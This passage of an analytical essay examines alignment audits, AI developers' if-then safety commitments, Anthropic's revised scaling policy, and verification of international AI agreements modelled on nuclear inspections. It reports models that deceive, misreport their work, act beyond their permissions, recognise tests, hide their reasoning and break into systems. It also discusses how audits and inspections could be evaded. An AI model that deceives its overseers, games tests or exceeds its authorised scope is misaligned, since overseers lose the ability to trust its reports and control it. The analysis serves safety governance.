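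The main objection is that a vague trigger doesn't bind the developer. Suppose a developer promises to stop if an audit finds "serious misalignment". When a valuable model fails the audit, the people who decide what "serious" means may be the same people who would lose money by stopping. If they can't define the word in a way that lets them continue, they can rewrite the promise.

Both sides can cite Anthropic's record. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was the first detailed set of if-then commitments from a leading AI company. When Anthropic reviewed the policy's first year, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests were not designed to establish the safety buffer it had promised (Anthropic 2026). These lapses were easy to identify because the promises were precise. Anthropic then loosened both promises, lengthening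 the interval between tests from three months to six and dropping the fixed buffer, because rushed tests were worse and nobody could calculate the buffer with confidence. Karnofsky recommends this kind of revision, but a critic could fairly say that Anthropic relaxed rules it had failed to meet.

Karnofsky replies that a promise can change behaviour without being unbreakable. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he credits the policy with getting Anthropic to build defences against prompts designed to get around a model's refusals on chemical and biological weapons (jailbreaks). This took work from many departments with other priorities, and a public goal with the leadership's support made the work harder to neglect. So the fear of embarrassment can get safeguards built. This is weaker evidence that the same fear could stop a developer from releasing a profitable model, because the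 safeguards allowed Anthropic to keep releasing models.

### Capability triggers and alignment triggers

Most existing commitments have capability triggers. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six triggers, all capabilities, and the early frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also relied on capability thresholds. One advantage of capability triggers is that a positive result can convince sceptics. If a model completes a dangerous task, the developer can show them the result and let them repeat the test.

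A negative result on a capability test is also easier to interpret, provided the model is performing as well as it can. A model that can't answer basic questions about growing a pathogen is unlikely to be able to guide someone through the whole process. The same reasoning doesn't work for alignment. A model that behaves well when it has little to gain from misbehaving may still misbehave when it has a lot to gain, and a scheming model would have reason to pass the easy tests. An alignment audit that finds nothing may therefore mean either that the model is aligned or that the auditors missed a problem.

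Buffers are also harder to set for alignment than for capabilities. Capabilities often improve over several generations of models, so a developer has some chance of noticing that a threshold is near. Nobody knows whether there would be similar warning of a hidden goal.

Capability triggers have turned out to be less clear than their designers hoped. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in which Anthropic announced changes to its policy, describes a "zone of ambiguity" about biological weapons. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are usually available by the time such a study ends.

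An alignment audit can also produce convincing evidence of misalignment, such as a transcript in which a model lies about its work, but it is hard to decide which results are bad enough to act on. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical promise, written in 2020, to pause AI development if a model showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. Models have since shown such behaviour, so the post concludes that companies should pause now. This argument is a fair challenge to anyone who would have signed the promise in 2020 but now looks for reasons not to keep it.

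A trigger that covers anything resembling deception would apply to nearly every current model, including those whose faults do little harm. A narrower trigger, such as concealed sabotage of safety research, would cause fewer stops but require audits with more detection power, because a model that conceals its sabotage is harder to catch than one that lies clumsily in a test.

### Who has to prove what

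A weak audit has opposite effects depending on who bears the burden of proof. Under the rule "stop if misalignment is found", a developer can go ahead unless auditors find a problem, so a weak audit lets misaligned models through. Under the rule "stop unless alignment is shown", the developer needs good evidence that the model is aligned before going ahead. A weak audit can't supply that evidence, so the rule blocks nearly every model.

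Suppose a developer audits 12 models a year, of which 10% are misaligned, and the audit flags 50% of misaligned models and 5% of sound ones. If the developer stops only when auditors flag a model, it will use an average of 0.6 misaligned models a year and needlessly stop about 0.5 sound ones. Suppose instead that it must show that a model has at most a 1% chance of being misaligned before using it. Even a model that passes this audit has a 5.5% chance of being misaligned, so no model qualifies. The developer then uses no misaligned models, but it also stops all the sound ones, an average of 10.8 a year.

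The stricter rule becomes workable suddenly as the audit's detection power rises. With these figures, an audit with 90% detection power can't clear any model, but one with just over 91% can clear 95% of the sound ones. Near that threshold, a small disagreement about the audit's accuracy determines whether the developer can release almost all of its sound models or none.

Karnofsky calls much the same problem a "grey zone", where a company can't make a good case that the risk is low or a compelling case that it is high. He expects AI companies to spend a long time there. Throughout that period, a company could continue under the rule "stop if misalignment is found" but not under "stop unless alignment is shown", so the choice of burden of proof largely decides the outcome before the audit begins.

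A developer can soften the stricter rule by applying it only to models that could do serious harm, or by accepting a safety case that draws on evidence other than the audit.

### False alarms and the will to keep a promise

Even a developer that sincerely intends to stop when auditors find a problem may lose patience with false alarms. Suppose it audits 12 sound models a year, and each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one needless stop is then 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%, within a year and 84% within three years.

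If misaligned models are rare, most stops will be unnecessary. With 1% of models misaligned and a detection power of 50%, about nine in ten flags would be false alarms. Managers who had already lost weeks of work to false alarms would have good reason to doubt the next flag, even if it were correct. Auditors might also become reluctant to raise an alarm, which would lower the detection power in practice.

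To keep the chance of a needless stop below 5% a year, the false-alarm rate would have to be below about 0.43%. Showing this with 95% confidence would require auditing about 700 sound models without a false alarm. No existing test of auditors has included nearly that many.

People will put up with frequent false alarms if each one does little harm. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons block a good deal of legitimate research. In a reply to critics that thezvi reprints, Amodei says this is necessary to miss very few dangerous requests. Biologists joke about the filters and competitors advertise more permissive models, but he intends to keep the filters. A false alarm from an alignment audit could halt a whole model, instead of interrupting one piece of work as a filter's does.

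A confirmation test can reduce needless stops. If the developer stops only when two independent audits flag a model, the false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 0.25%, and the chance of a needless stop over 12 audits falls from 46% to 3%. But if half of the false alarms are shared, because some harmless habit misleads both audits, the chance is still 27%. A second audit also gives misaligned models another chance to pass, so it should look for the cause of the first result, for example by searching the training data for anything that might have taught the model the flagged behavior.

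The developer also has to decide what to do while it waits. In a graded response, it quickly answers the first flag with a less disruptive, reversible step, such as removing the model's access to the internet and to important code, and stops fully only if a second audit confirms the flag. Suppose the first step sets the developer back by the equivalent of one week and a full stop sets it back by 12 weeks. In the example with 12 sound models, a developer that stopped fully at every flag would lose an average of 7.2 weeks a year to false alarms. With the graded response, it would lose about one week if the two audits erred independently, or about 4.3 weeks if they shared half of their false alarms.

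Anthropic has already used a milder first step. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes a threshold for models that can copy themselves and operate independently. Reaching it originally triggered stronger safeguards automatically, but since October 2024 it has led to further evaluation and faster preparation of those safeguards. Anthropic made the change because it no longer thought that abilities at the original threshold justified the full response. Graded responses can therefore weaken a promise, unless the developer also says in advance what evidence would lead to the next step.

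### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Before Anthropic rewrote its policy on 24 February 2026, it had described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that a footnote in the old policy contained an escape clause. The later version of this clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. Many readers still thought the pledge was unconditional, and Karnofsky says Anthropic is responsible for giving that impression.

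Version 3.0 removed the general pledge. Anthropic now promises to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations, both involving models powerful enough to roughly double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

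Both promises require Anthropic to know a lot about its rivals, and the company admits that it often won't have enough information. Neither promise applies if the evidence is unclear, so the burden of proof is on whoever wants Anthropic to stop. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the decision. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

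The old policy also required that, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company identify the main risks from misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to an acceptable level. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that such judgements were becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Version 3.0 drops the requirement. It recommends that all developers make a strong argument that their models won't carry out catastrophic sabotage, but commits Anthropic only to reporting on its models' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk. Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation but doesn't guarantee it, partly because models may get better at detecting and manipulating tests.

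Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. Ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade others to act, and the political climate had turned against regulation. A single company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards planned for more capable models. Anthropic also argued that if it paused alone, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds that the old pledge distorted the company's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down alone, with little visible benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models fell short of the thresholds, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. He also expects that if a company paused alone on ambiguous evidence, outsiders would think it was raising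 a false alarm.

Karnofsky's account suggests a general problem with commitments. The more a developer would lose by admitting that a trigger has occurred, the more it needs someone who wouldn't share that loss to judge whether it has. Anthropic instead reduced what it would lose. That may make its risk reports more honest, as Karnofsky hopes, but the company is no longer obliged to stop when it reports that a model is dangerous.

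Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also think a pause would have alarmed the public and governments in a way that a written report won't, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Nathan Calvin lists the rewrite among decisions he thinks are inconsistent with Anthropic's stated concern for safety, while Amodei defends the rewrite as necessary flexibility.

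On balance, though, Williams and Freund would rather Anthropic be honest about its limits than make a promise it wouldn't keep. They had already doubted that it would pause. They also argued that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. It did so in June, when it proposed letting governments block releases.

Anthropic partly replaced the pledge with public goals that it describes as ambitious but achievable. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it met one of them, an automated search for jailbreaks, almost three months early. This supports Karnofsky's view that realistic goals get work done. It doesn't show what Anthropic would do if an audit of a valuable model went badly, because no goal of this kind requires it to give up a release.

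### OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra

Karnofsky doubted that any leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. Seven months later, OpenAI gave up a major release after poor alignment results, but apparently not because of a policy.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. In internal tests, the model sometimes carried on without asking for permission, or used outside tools when this was unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, and sometimes misreported what it had done. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the model had improved at persisting with difficult tasks. OpenAI may have faced a trade-off, since a model more determined to finish a task may also be more willing to ignore limits.

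On 28 September, OpenAI said it had cancelled the release. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI will train the underlying model further for later versions of GPT-6.

None of the press reports identifies a published rule that required OpenAI not to go ahead with Astra. They mention a bar and safety standards but give no figure that the model had to reach. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers dangerous capabilities, whereas Astra's reported faults were dishonesty and exceeding its instructions. OpenAI may have had a precise internal rule, but outsiders couldn't have used it to predict the decision or to object if the company had gone ahead.

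The decision was commercially costly. It came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and Anthropic launched a new model the same day. But OpenAI had reasons besides the test results to be cautious. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, a Senate hearing on rogue AI was due that week, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks. We can't tell from one case whether OpenAI would have made the same choice without these other pressures.

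The tests did not need high detection power to be useful, because they found faults that OpenAI could observe and compare with the previous model's, and OpenAI acted on them. Detection power would have mattered more if Astra had passed, since weak tests can miss faults. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, also reports Jain as saying that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for public release, so the decision is weak evidence of what it would tolerate in a model used only by its staff.

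Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. OpenAI was willing in September, and so was Anthropic in November, when it delayed a training run without a specific finding to prompt it. A developer could bind itself by promising not to release a model that misreports its actions more often than its predecessor did in the same tests, unless an outside evaluator judged the difference harmless. Astra would probably have triggered this commitment.

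A promise to hold back a model after a bad audit result would still need a sound condition for lifting the hold. A retrained model might do better only because it recognises the tests, so the outside evaluator would need to check records of the model's ordinary work before agreeing to its release.

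## Could audits support an international agreement?

An agreement between rival governments has the same weakness as a developer's promise, because each party decides for itself whether to keep it. Each government also fears that if it restrains its own companies, the other will secretly let its companies race ahead. Each would therefore want to inspect the other. Inspectors could plausibly learn to check whether a rival had tested its models as agreed, but checking whether those models are aligned is much harder.

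### What states might verify

A government might want to verify four things about a rival's AI development:

| Claim | What an inspector could observe | What the host could hide |
|---|---|---|
| The state uses no more computing power than agreed | Satellite images, data centres, electricity use | A secret data centre, or chips spread over many small sites |
| No banned training run took place | Chip records, traffic between chips, power readings | Training disguised as permitted work |
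| The host ran the agreed tests on the model it actually uses | Test results, the model's digital fingerprint, a sample of its replies | A substitute model, or further training after the test |
| The model is aligned | Its behaviour and, if the host agrees, its training data and internal workings | Incriminating records, though the host may not know about the fault either |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the policy research organisation RAND, covers the first three claims. It describes six sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features built into AI chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three, which depend on people, are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies.

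The host would declare what its chips have been doing, and inspectors would repeat part of that work on computers they trust to check the results. They would also compare the declared work with the amount of computing implied by the sensors' power readings. If 10,000 chips ran for 90 days, the host has 900,000 chip-days to account for. If its declared projects explain only 700,000, it may have used the other 200,000 for a secret training run.

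Most of this technology is unfinished. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress, but that whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) agree that many of the ideal tools aren't yet feasible, but argue that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often substitute for them. Verification therefore depends partly on how much intrusion governments will accept.

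A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. Suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of noticing false records at a declared data centre, an 80% chance of noticing a substitute model and a 30% chance of finding a secret data centre. The state will build the secret data centre, so the whole system has only a 30% chance of catching it, and improving the other checks won't raise that chance. Combining several ways of finding secret data centres would help, unless they share a weakness. For example, a small, loyal team could defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews.

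Baker and colleagues designed their methods for work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. Changing a model's behaviour can take far less. Sheshadri and colleagues planted some of their hidden faults with only 6,000 training conversations. A state could therefore declare a large training run honestly, pass the inspection, and then alter the model with further training too brief for many of these methods to detect.

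None of this shows that a model is aligned. Baker and colleagues treat choosing the rules, and improving the tests those rules rely on, as separate unsolved problems. Perfect inspections could prove that a state had run an agreed alignment audit and reported the result honestly, but if that audit catches half of misaligned models, the other half will still pass.

### How much detection would deter a breach

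Inspectors don't have to catch every breach to prevent most of them, because a state may decide that the risk of being caught is too high. Suppose a state gains G from a breach that nobody detects and suffers a net loss of P if inspectors catch it, both compared with complying. If they catch it with probability d, the breach is worth on average:

(1 − d)G − dP

A state that cares only about this average will comply when it is negative, which means when:

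d > G / (G + P)

A detection power just over 20% is enough if the loss is four times the gain (P = 4G), but inspectors need more than 80% if the loss is a quarter of the gain (P = G/4).

Inspections can deter a state from breaching an agreement with a much lower detection rate than an audit needs to certify a model, because a state that fears getting caught may never commit the breach. If one model in ten is misaligned, an audit must catch about 91% of misaligned models to certify a model at a 1% risk tolerance. The chance of being caught doesn't affect whether a model is misaligned, so every miss leaves a misaligned model in use.

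A breach that takes a long time is easier to deter. If a secret training run lasted a year and inspectors visited every month, a chance of just under 2% of discovering it on each visit would give a 20% chance overall, assuming the visits' results were independent.

Other complications raise the threshold:

| Situation | Detection power needed if P = 4G | If P = G/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 20% | 80% |
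| Inspectors wrongly accuse 20% of compliant states, which then also lose P | 36% | 84% |
| Other states act on only half of the breaches that inspectors find | 40% | Impossible |
| The state keeps its gain even when caught, and P is a separate penalty | 25% | Impossible |

False accusations weaken deterrence because a state that might be punished anyway has less to gain by complying. The threshold becomes (G + fP)/(G + P), where f is the false-alarm rate. The last row is especially relevant to AI because once a state has trained and copied a forbidden model, other states may be able to punish it but not take the model away. The threshold is then G/P, which no inspector can meet if the penalty is smaller than the gain. Inspectors would therefore need to discover the violation during the training run.

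Nobody can measure G and P for a real government. A government that expects a secret lead in AI to bring lasting military superiority might think G was enormous. If it valued the gain at 99 times the penalty, inspectors would need to catch 99% of breaches, about as demanding as certifying a model for high-stakes use. The penalty may also be hard to enforce, although the other side can stop complying too, which requires no court or sanctions.

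Deterrence also works only on choices. A government can choose to hide a data centre or skip a test, but it doesn't choose to have a misaligned model if the fault arose by accident and its developers missed it. Threatening a larger penalty could persuade the government to look harder for such faults, but would have no effect on those its auditors can't find.

If a state is penalised whenever anyone finds misalignment in one of its models, it has a reason to run weak audits and hide bad results. An agreement would do better to penalise a state for failing to run the agreed audit, concealing the result or using a model that failed. Inspectors could then deter neglect and dishonesty with only a moderate chance of catching violations, but the agreement would still protect against accidental misalignment only as well as the audit could detect it.

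### What nuclear inspectors can measure

The International Atomic Energy Agency has decades of experience with inspections meant to deter states from diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. In the 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary, the agency acknowledges that absolute assurance is impossible and says that inspections deter states "through the risk of early detection".

The agency can plan its inspections around a physical amount called a "significant quantity". This is the approximate amount of material at which the agency can't rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg for plutonium, and for highly enriched uranium it is an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235.

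The agency also estimates that a state would need about 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium metal into parts for a weapon, and 1 to 3 months if the plutonium is still in used reactor fuel. The IAEA's 2001 glossary gives corresponding detection goals: one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium outside used fuel, three months for either in used fuel, and a year for material that needs more processing, such as low-enriched uranium. Even the one-month goal could be too slow for plutonium metal.

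Inspectors can then calculate how many containers to check. The formula in the 2022 glossary is:

n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

N is the number of containers, β is the miss rate the inspectors will accept, and D is the number of containers a state would have to empty to obtain a significant quantity. Suppose a store has 100 containers, each holding 1 kg of plutonium. A state would have to empty eight to get a significant quantity, which is 8 kg. To have a 90% chance of opening at least one of those eight, inspectors must check 26 containers. For a 20% chance, they need to check only three.

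The agency uses either of these targets or an intermediate one of 50%, depending on the situation. The actual chance of detection can be lower, because instruments may fail to show that material is missing. The agency usually keeps the false-alarm rate of its statistical tests low, for example at 1%, to limit how many false leads it has to investigate. It doesn't derive its targets from a deterrence formula, and regards deterrence as essentially impossible to quantify.

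The comparison with nuclear material is fairly good for computing power, because inspectors can count chips and compare the work those chips could have done with the work the host declares, much as the IAEA compares the material in a store with the store's records. The IAEA's history also supports the warning about weak checks. Its inspections once concentrated on sites that states had declared, and it had to broaden them in the 1990s after the discovery of undeclared nuclear material and activities elsewhere.

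The comparison doesn't hold for alignment, because misalignment has no agreed physical measure. Nobody can say whether the equivalent of 8 kg of plutonium is a model that lies in 2% of tests or one that breaks into a real network once in 20,000 runs. Without a threshold, states can't calculate how many tests would give a 20% or 90% chance of finding a dangerous fault.

A state needs time to turn plutonium into a weapon, but a misaligned model might do harm as soon as someone gives it the necessary access. Taking plutonium from a store also leaves less of it there, whereas copying a model leaves the original unchanged, so an inspector who finds the original in place can't tell from this how many copies exist.

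### Testing a rival's model without taking it

An alignment audit between rivals would expose some of the most valuable secrets in the industry. A model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Auditors also want the training data, which proved decisive in Anthropic's 2025 auditing exercise. An agreement that keeps this data secret may make the audit less likely to detect misalignment.

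Baker and colleagues suggest using small computer clusters that both sides can physically secure. The host could load its model onto such a cluster, run the agreed tests and release only the results. Each side would have to examine the equipment for hidden ways to steal data or falsify results. Checking the chips would be a problem if they came from a supplier that one side didn't trust.

This arrangement suits fixed tests better than investigations. An alignment auditor chooses each question based on the previous answers, and over a long investigation those answers could reveal a lot about how the developer built the model. An AI agent could investigate inside the sealed cluster and report only a verdict. But the host might suspect that its rival had designed the agent to exaggerate faults, and the rival might suspect that the host had trained its model to recognise the agent. Existing auditing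 agents also miss many planted faults.

If an audit report lists instructions that make a model ignore its safeguards, the rival government could use them in an attack. The host would therefore want the report to include as little detail as possible, even though the inspectors would need details to convince anyone that a fault was real.

Inspectors must also confirm that the model they audit is the one the host uses. The IAEA faces a similar problem with nuclear material. Its glossary describes how a state might borrow material from another site during an inspection, or replace missing fuel with dummies. The agency's seals show whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit, so inspectors don't have to measure everything again.

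A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from an AI model's weights, could serve as the equivalent of a seal. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. Inspectors would record the fingerprint during the audit, and chips with suitable security features could later report the fingerprint of the model they were running.

Without such chips, inspectors could take a random sample of the host's recorded replies, give the audited model the same inputs and check whether its replies match. The same model can give slightly different results on different runs, so engineers would first need to control or allow for this variation. If the host used a substitute model for 1% of its replies, a sample of 299 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If it used the substitute for one reply in a million, inspectors would need to check about 3 million for the same chance.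 Sampling would not help if the host ran the substitute in a secret data centre and kept its replies out of the records.

Testing a rival's public products over the internet would be much simpler for inspectors, but Baker and colleagues point out several weaknesses. Inspectors would learn nothing about models that a government or company uses privately. A dishonest host might recognise the inspectors' questions or internet addresses and send them specially prepared answers. The models may also recognise tests and behave better during them, so good results could be misleading for two separate reasons. Inspectors also couldn't tell from replies alone how the developer trained the model.

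A matching fingerprint proves only that a model's weights are the same as the ones audited. An agent with access to the internet and a company's code can do things that the same model couldn't do in an isolated test. An agreement would therefore have to specify which tools, permissions and instructions the audit covered, and which changes would require a new audit.

### When an audit finding is disputed

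If an audit that is only moderately accurate flags a rival's model as dangerous, the chance that the flag is correct may be slightly above 50%. The rival and the inspectors could then disagree in good faith about whether the model is dangerous or the flag is a false alarm.

More evidence might not settle the argument. After Claude broke into real organisations during security tests, Anthropic blamed a configuration mistake and its critics blamed the model, although the company had recorded the events. Rival governments would have less reason to trust each other's explanations, and each would gain if the other had to withdraw a leading model.

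If a broken seal or a camera failure raises suspicion, IAEA inspectors can usually check the nuclear material itself by measuring what is in the container. The agency also treats a refusal to let inspectors in as a possible anomaly, so a state can't avoid suspicion by keeping them out. Once the agency reports an apparent breach, other governments decide what to do about it, mainly through the UN Security Council.

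An AI agreement could borrow the rule about refusals and the separation between inspectors and enforcers, but it has no equivalent of weighing the plutonium. It could instead specify in advance what happens after inspectors report a fault. The host might have to disconnect the model from the internet at once while auditors from a neutral country repeated the investigation, and withdraw it fully only if they confirmed the fault. The host would then lose less from a false alarm, and inspectors would have less reason to hold back a doubtful finding.

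Without a procedure like this, false alarms would do more damage between rivals than inside a company, where one might delay work by a few weeks. A single false alarm could convince one rival that the other was using inspections to harm it, and end the agreement.

Disputes over procedure should be easier to resolve, because records and witnesses can usually show whether a state ran a test on a particular date or let inspectors into a building. This is another reason for an agreement to define breaches as failures to test, report or allow access, and to treat a bad audit result as the start of an investigation.

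### The request for tools to pace AI

Some of the people who build frontier models want governments to start developing verification before they need it. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures, including those of Amodei, several of Anthropic's co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter.

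The letter warns that automated AI research could make capabilities grow faster than people can understand or control them. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, the letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace, but it doesn't call for a slowdown now.

The letter doesn't specify those tools. One signatory, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, said that transparency wouldn't be enough to solve an international race, and that governments also needed the capacity for "credible, verifiable international coordination". Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, thought coordination between the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

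A signatory from Google DeepMind, whom thezvi names only as Xerxes, wrote that researchers can test whether an AI system behaves well, but can't yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. He concluded that countries need the option of a coordinated slowdown. A slowdown that limited computing power wouldn't have to wait for better audits, because inspectors could check compliance without determining whether any model was aligned.

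China's early reaction to proposals for pacing was hostile. In September, Amodei included coordination with authoritarian governments as the last of three steps, after coordination among democracies. According to Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, Xi Jinping called this a "Cold War playbook". Alberto also quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which accused the plan of trying to curb China's AI development and shut the country out of global governance. President Trump also rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins".

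The Chinese objection matters for the design of inspections. A limit that froze the current ranking of countries would hurt the follower more than the leader, so the follower would gain more from cheating. If American companies also supplied the tests, the chips and the auditors, China would have reason to doubt the findings. Joint control over the tests would reduce that doubt, but the limit would still hurt the follower more.

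### What the United States and China have agreed

China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two governments nonetheless discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi visited Washington in late September. At the summit, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for communicating about incidents.

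*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official versions, which are almost identical except for the name of the talks. The White House calls them the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese State Council calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording and that all parties could deepen their discussions and seek consensus.

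Both versions describe talks and a communication channel, and neither mentions inspections. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) adds that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said one trigger for the channel might be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Australia has already reported a cross-border case, in which an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also quoted by VOA, expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

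Triolo also pointed out that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, because it can't pass on a warning it never received. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to tell each other about. Even with these rules, the channel would depend on each side's honesty, and a government might keep quiet about an incident that exposed a weakness or a secret project.

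The US-China dialogue came closer to the subject of audits on 10 November, when the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a speech that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). At the same event, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called for cooperation in fields including technology and for careful management of differences, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026). HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) says the talks were due to continue in Shenzhen, where leaders of Asia-Pacific countries were meeting on 18 and 19 November.

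According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the September results may be close to the most that the relationship allows. He still thought talks could build confidence and help both governments understand the risks. Exchanging test methods would be a modest way to do this, since neither side would have to hand over a model. Each country could build models with planted faults, have the other's auditors examine them, and compare the detection and false-alarm rates. Both governments would then know how well an audit worked on those faults before they had to argue about its findings on a real model.

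## Do unreliable audits strengthen the case for slowing development?

Slowing AI development appeals to people who distrust alignment audits, because inspectors can check a limit on computing power without one. Their argument has four steps:

1. The more capable a misaligned model is, the more harm it could do.
2. Alignment audits can't yet rule out that a capable model is misaligned.
3. Better audits take time to develop.
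4. Developers should therefore hold back more capable models until audits improve.

Amodei made this kind of argument in September 2026, saying that developers should slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to work on alignment.

Someone can accept the first two steps and still reject the fourth, because a delay that didn't improve audits would only postpone the danger, and delay has its own drawbacks.

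### Why more capable models might need better audits

Amodei's main example is the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, agents more capable than the ones in that attack, but no more misaligned, could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The timing is his judgement and depends on how fast he expects capabilities to grow.

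An audit needs more detection power as the possible loss grows relative to the benefit. If greater capability increased both proportionally, the same audit would still be good enough.

The first step therefore holds only if the possible loss grows faster than the benefit. This is plausible once a model can resist being switched off, since people can usually limit the damage from a model they can still stop. It is less obvious for a model that only writes better code. In his November essay, Amodei also argues that well-built AI systems will be among the best defences against careless or malicious ones, which would limit the possible loss.

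AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that people and organisations will remain in control of advanced AI and that its largest effects will take decades. If that is right, drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse, and governments should focus on making society resilient.

The second step has better support, because auditors miss many planted faults and nobody has measured how many natural ones they miss. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* describes the case of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In safety tests, the model recognized about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

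The testers' uncertainty is not evidence that Astra was misaligned, and someone who thinks misalignment is very rare might reasonably have released it too. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, thinks the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is above 10%, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. For someone with his estimate, an inconclusive audit is a strong reason to wait.

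### Would extra time improve audits?

Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense when people first proposed one in 2023, because nobody had a good answer to "what would you do with the extra time?" Models then were too weak to deceive anyone much or act coherently on their own. He compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says today's models offer almost endless insight into what can go wrong.

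His explanation also suggests a limit to what waiting can achieve. If researchers couldn't study deception until models were capable of it, they may not be able to study the next generation's faults until somebody builds it, and a long freeze would leave them with only today's models to study.

Researchers still have plenty to do with today's models. They could build hundreds more planted-fault models and test auditors on them, which would take mainly time and money. They could also look for methods that work on AuditBench's hardest models, though nobody knows how long that would take. Time alone is less likely to produce a confirmed example of a model deceiving people strategically, which Smith and colleagues say is missing.

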